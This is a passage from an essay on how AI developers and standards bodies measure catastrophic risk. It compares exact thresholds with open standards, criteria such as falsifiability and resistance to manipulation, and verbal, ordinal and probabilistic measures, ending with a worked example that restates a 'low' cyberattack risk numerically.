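The strongest reason to want exact rules is that outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do or determine whether they have kept their word. Exact rules also make it easier to see when a company weakens them. If Anthropic replaced "double" with "triple", outsiders would notice, but it could gradually demand more before calling help "significant" without changing its written policy. Mowshowitz expects companies to change thresholds that their models cross without obvious harm, and argues that they should honour them anyway.

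Rules are easier to game, however. A company with a cut-off of 85% on a test can stop improving the model's score at 84%, or choose a stricter way of marking the answers. A company may also follow a rule honestly after the rule has stopped making sense, as when models do so well on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. If the policy demands a "strong argument" that a model is safe, the company will find it harder to rely on a single convenient score, and reviewers can consider dangers that nobody foresaw when the company wrote the policy.

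That advantage depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether an argument is adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. METR could publish its disagreement about the August report but couldn't overrule them. An open-ended standard that a company applies to itself gives outsiders little protection, especially when delay would be expensive.

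Companies can use an exact rule to start a review and an open standard to decide its outcome. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding consequences. Suppose it had promised to bring in outside reviewers once the best estimate of acceleration reached 1.5. Its own estimate in August was just below 2, so the review would have been required whether or not the true figure had reached 2. The reviewers could then have spent their time judging how dangerous the acceleration was.

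## By what criteria do researchers judge a risk measure precise or rigorous enough?

People who want a more "precise" or "rigorous" measure of AI risk may want different things. Some want a definition, while others want a narrower estimate or a method that outsiders can check. A measure can have one of these without the others.

### Eight criteria

A measure needs a defined meaning. IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for risk assessment (*Risk management*, 2019), treats vague and ambiguous language as a form of uncertainty, alongside randomness and lack of knowledge. Numbers can be ambiguous too. Standards Malaysia's *Risk Management* (2021), a national edition of the same text, gives the example of a supplier with a 5% chance of failing to deliver. The figure could mean 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, and it doesn't specify a time period. The European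 Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* likewise requires a well-defined question before experts give probabilities.

A well-defined claim may still be impossible to prove wrong, which is the main concern of SaferAI's researchers. Internal consistency is a separate criterion. Probabilities must obey the rules of probability, and IEC 31010 generally rules out arithmetic on ordinal scales. But consistent figures can be badly wrong. According to *Risk Assessment of Gas Leakage from School Laboratories*, the risk researcher Terje Aven distinguishes four criteria for risk figures: whether they match the true risk, express the assessor's own uncertainty, cover all the uncertainty, and concern the right quantities. Nobody can check whether figures for an AI catastrophe match the true risk, so the other three criteria matter more.

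IEC 31010 recommends checking that different people get similar results from the same model, but such agreement does not guarantee accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current AI risk measurement generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision. It separately finds that the tests often have weak validity, which better repeatability would not fix.

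A reader should also be able to see how the evidence led to the result. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies' safety frameworks with international standards. They found that the frameworks often do not state how test results translate into severity and likelihood, and they recommend making this link transparent. EFSA records experts' reasons for a similar purpose.

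IEC 31010 also states that results should be no more precise than the data and methods allow, and that the form of the output should suit the decision. These two criteria can conflict, because a decision may need a more precise estimate than the evidence can support.

The last criterion is resistance to manipulation. In their 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues ask how to stop developers from deliberately putting systems in the wrong category. They also warn about shifting baselines. If a company compares each new model only with its predecessor, a 20% increase in risk may look acceptable every time, but after ten such increases the risk is about six times as high. Outside assessors may not prevent manipulation. In some early audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block negative findings.

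| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Defined meaning | Given all the facts, could people agree on whether the event happened? |
| Possibility of being proved wrong | Can the assessor name a result that would count against the claim? |
| Internal consistency | Do the figures for the parts fit the figure for the whole? |
| Agreement between assessors | Would another qualified team get a similar result? |
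| Visible path from evidence to result | Can a reader change one input and redo the calculation? |
| No excess precision | Would the reported digits survive equally reasonable assumptions? |
| Fitness for the decision | Does the measure help someone choose between the available options? |
| Resistance to manipulation | Could a developer improve the result without reducing the risk? |

### What could prove a claim wrong

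SaferAI argues against words such as "significantly" because predictions that use them are much harder to falsify than numerical ones. Almost any result fits a prediction that damage from cyberattacks will rise "significantly", but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and consistent yearly figures show no change, there is good reason to revise the model.

There are good reasons to prefer measurable claims, but for rare events a number alone is not enough. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%, it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and by then the technology would be very different.

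Past data can sometimes rule out high estimates. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of one. For instance, if a type of attack has not happened in 20 years and its yearly probability has been constant, that probability is very unlikely to be above about 14%. But this bound describes the past, and AI may have changed the probability since. Murray and colleagues therefore also want to publish predictions of uplift studies' results before the studies are run. Such a study can show within months that an estimate of AI's help to attackers was wrong, although it can't confirm the estimate of total damage.

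### Numbers by default, or according to purpose

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers. These are categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that a developer has chosen in advance. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report a preference for numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. They consider cybersecurity a promising case because it has an established baseline and an incident-reporting system, and because small harms will probably appear before large ones.

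For some risks, Caputo and colleagues think the error bars on a numerical estimate would be unacceptably large. In those cases, they say developers should work systematically through representative scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that comes fully true and lower tiers for partial versions of it. If that is impossible too, developers should use tiers based on what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative, but they hope researchers will eventually learn to quantify loss of control.

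They don't specify how large an error bar is too large. One reasonable answer is any error bar that covers tiers requiring very different responses. Suppose the tiers are divided at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 30 that could be wrong by a factor of two runs from 15 to 60, which falls within a single tier. If it could be wrong by a factor of 30, it runs from 1 to 900 and covers three tiers.

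For borderline cases, Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers that grow with measurement error and with the severity of the tier. An estimate of 8 deaths that could be wrong by a factor of two would then go into the tier that starts at 10. *The Singapore Consensus* makes the related point that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. These margins will subject some safe models to unnecessary restrictions, so imprecision causes problems even when a developer handles it cautiously.

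IEC 31010 has no such default. Assessors begin with the decision and work out whether it needs qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative information. Standards Malaysia's edition describes the three kinds as follows:

- **Qualitative:** descriptions or ranked levels, such as "minor" and "major".
- **Semi-quantitative:** a mixture, such as a numerical likelihood with a severity rating, or levels with numerical boundaries.
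- **Quantitative:** likelihood and consequences on ratio scales, with appropriate units.

Assessors can compare qualitative and semi-quantitative results only with others measured in the same way, and can't directly add them up. This is a serious limitation for a regulator who wants to know the total risk from several companies. The standard also warns that quantitative results can lose information. For example, multiplying likelihood by consequence can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. Where the source of a risk is clear but the possible consequences are not, the standard accepts that a valid estimate of its size may be impossible.

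The two positions mostly differ over who has to justify their choice. The Oxford memo puts the burden of justification on developers who don't use numbers, while IEC 31010 requires the assessor to match any measure to its purpose. Ziosi and colleagues, in their comparison of frameworks and standards, want companies to explain whichever approach they use. Stelling and colleagues build a preference for numbers into their scoring. They gave one company 0% for a fully numerical risk tolerance and 10% for a partly numerical one, the 10% only because the company mentioned that it hoped to improve the quantification of risks.

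### The strength of the knowledge behind a number

Terje Aven, of the University of Stavanger, argues that a probability is incomplete without a judgement of the knowledge behind it. He writes a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the assessor's background knowledge. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) points out that the same probability can rest on abundant data and reliable models, or on strong assumptions and almost no data.

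Aven's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* considers food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the supporting knowledge is strong enough. By that standard, a developer can't show that a model is safe just by estimating a tiny probability of harm. *Out of sight but still in mind* warns against disregarding a severe event because of its low estimated probability if little knowledge supports that estimate.

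Flage and colleagues call knowledge weak if any one of these conditions holds:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- The phenomena are poorly understood, or models of them predict badly.

Knowledge is rated strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models are as accurate as required. Anything between strong and weak is rated medium. These ratings are vague too, since "very reasonable" and "broadly agree" have borderline cases. And because there are no data on AI catastrophes, the knowledge behind every estimate of their probability would be rated weak, so the rating can't be used to tell which estimate is better.

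In their next step, which is more useful for AI, the assessor changes each assumption and sees how much the estimated risk rises. In their example, an engineer assumes that a gas leak will ignite immediately, then recalculates the expected deaths for a delay of 30 seconds. An assumption is critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and changing it greatly increases the estimated risk. Anthropic's assumption that its models lack strong covert capabilities seems critical, because many of Anthropic's other claims depend on it.

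Some statisticians object that probability already expresses all of a person's uncertainty, and that analysts only need better ways to elicit it. Flage and colleagues find this plausible when the person who estimates the risk also makes the decision. Usually, however, someone else has to rely on the estimate without seeing what it is based on. Regulators and the public are in this position even when an AI company assesses its own model. Belief and Plausibility also separate evidence from ignorance, but a short description in words would tell these readers which evidence is missing.

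A description of the knowledge behind a risk estimate is useful only if it accompanies the estimate. A checklist by Aven covers whether assessors have rated the strength of that knowledge, included the rating in the risk description and tried to improve the knowledge where it is weak. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a way to carry such ratings through a whole safety argument.

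### The argument over false precision

Critics of numerical estimates say that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Flage and colleagues describe an analyst who knows little about a process and has to divide the probability among five outcomes. The analyst might write 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 and still feel that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but someone who saw only the numbers could not tell.

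One reply is that an analyst can give a range, as SaferAI's experts did. Another is that an analyst who uses a vague word is making the same guess, but readers cannot see it. In the earlier example of a choice between release, restrictions and delay, unrestricted release was best only if the probability of serious harm was below about 3.3%. A developer who accepted those pay-offs and released the model without restrictions because the risk was "low" would be acting as if the probability was below that threshold, but nobody could challenge this assumption because the developer had not stated it.

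The reply is convincing when someone uses the word to justify a decision, but it doesn't show that the developer has a more exact estimate in mind, since a risk of 2% or 0.01% would justify release. The developer may only be able to say honestly that the risk is "below 3%", which is numerical but coarse.

Flage and colleagues object that giving a range makes the analyst choose two numbers, each of which may be arbitrary. In their experience, assessors also need a lot of training to think in intervals. When knowledge is poor and unstructured, they recommend keeping a single probability, describing the knowledge behind it, and adding a range only if the information supports a specific one.

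That can happen when experts agree on how a harm would arise but disagree about one input to the estimate. Suppose they agree that the yearly probability of a serious attack is 2% multiplied by the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. If one expert puts that share at 5% and another at 50%, they can both accept a range from 0.1% to 1%.

An analyst can test for false precision by repeating the calculation with other reasonable assumptions. If an estimate of 3.7% changes to 1.2% or 9%, the ".7" is meaningless, and "roughly 1% to 10%" is a fairer summary. Calling the risk "low" would be too imprecise, because it omits an upper limit that the analysis supports. Coarse terms can lose real information, as the rounding study found for the best forecasters.

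### Comparing the five kinds of measure

The table describes each measure as people typically use it, and assumes that the two probability measures come with a clear event and period.

| Criterion | Verbal rating | Ordinal score | Fuzzy membership | Imprecise probability | Point probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined meaning | Weak: "low" has no set limit | Partial: depends on how well someone describes each level | Partial: the curve is exact, but 0.7 may have no agreed meaning | Good: the limits are probabilities of a stated event | Good: 4% works like a draw from an urn with 4% red balls |
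| Can be proved wrong | Weak: few outcomes contradict "low" | Partial: new tests can show that a level is wrong | Weak: no outcome favours 0.7 over 0.6 | Partial: a wide range fits almost anything | Partial: works for frequent events but not rare ones |
| Internal consistency | Weak: words have no rules for combination | Partial: order is safe, but products are not | Partial: the rules are exact but mishandle related claims | Good: each probability in the set obeys the usual rules | Good: anyone can check the sums |
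| Agreement between assessors | Weak: a shared word can hide different estimates | Partial: written criteria help | Weak: analysts can choose different curves | Partial: people may share a range but not a number | Weak: extinction forecasts differ 250-fold |
| Visible path | Weak: the last step is usually a judgement | Partial: a rubric shows how answers become scores | Good: anyone can rerun published rules | Partial: each end needs its own explanation | Partial: clear in a model but hidden in a forecast |
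| No excess precision | Good: it claims little | Good: until someone calculates with it | Weak: little evidence can separate 0.70 from 0.71 | Good: the width can show limited evidence | Weak: 4% looks the same on any evidence |
| Fitness for the decision | Partial: enough for rough sorting | Partial: can trigger a planned response | Partial: handles borderline cases but not likelihood | Partial: may not single out one option | Good: gives expected costs directly |
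| Resistance to manipulation | Weak: its meaning can drift unnoticed | Partial: fixed criteria help, but cut-offs invite gaming | Weak: a different curve changes the score | Partial: a developer can widen the range to avoid being wrong | Partial: changes are visible, but inputs are easy to adjust |

Counting the "good" entries does not show which measure is best, because the entries are themselves ordinal and the importance of each criterion varies by use. Some of the weaknesses are also easy to repair. If a developer defines "low" as a probability below 1% a year, the word names an imprecise probability and shares most of its strengths.

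### Restating a "low" risk

Suppose a company calls the risk of a major cyberattack with its model's help "low". A fuller (and entirely invented) statement might read:

> The probability that attackers use this model to write code for a cyberattack causing at least $1 billion of damage during 2027 is between 0.2% and 2%, assuming the current safeguards stay in place. We expect one to four capable groups to try. Each has a 10% to 25% chance of getting past the safeguards, based on a test in which specialists succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts. We estimate that 2% of the groups that get past them would cause this much damage. Our knowledge is weak because there are no past cases and our experts disagree about the number of groups. We will revise the estimate if specialists succeed in more than 25% of attempts, or if investigators confirm an attack of this kind that costs over $100 million.

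Readers can now replace any figure or assumption they doubt. Someone who expects ten groups would get an upper limit of about 5%. If thieves copied the model and removed its safeguards, every group would get through, and the range would rise to about 2% to 8%.

A year without an attack would still provide little evidence about whether the overall range was right. But an independent team could repeat the 200 attempts, which would test one of the inputs and make it harder for the company to choose a convenient figure. The event also still has borderline cases, such as an attack in which the attackers used the model for only a few unimportant lines of code.

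The least reliable figure is the company's estimate that 2% of successful groups would cause $1 billion of damage, because the company gives no evidence or range for it. If the true share could be four times lower or higher, the overall range should run from 0.05% to 8%. That may be too wide to decide whether to release the model, but the company would know which figure to investigate first.
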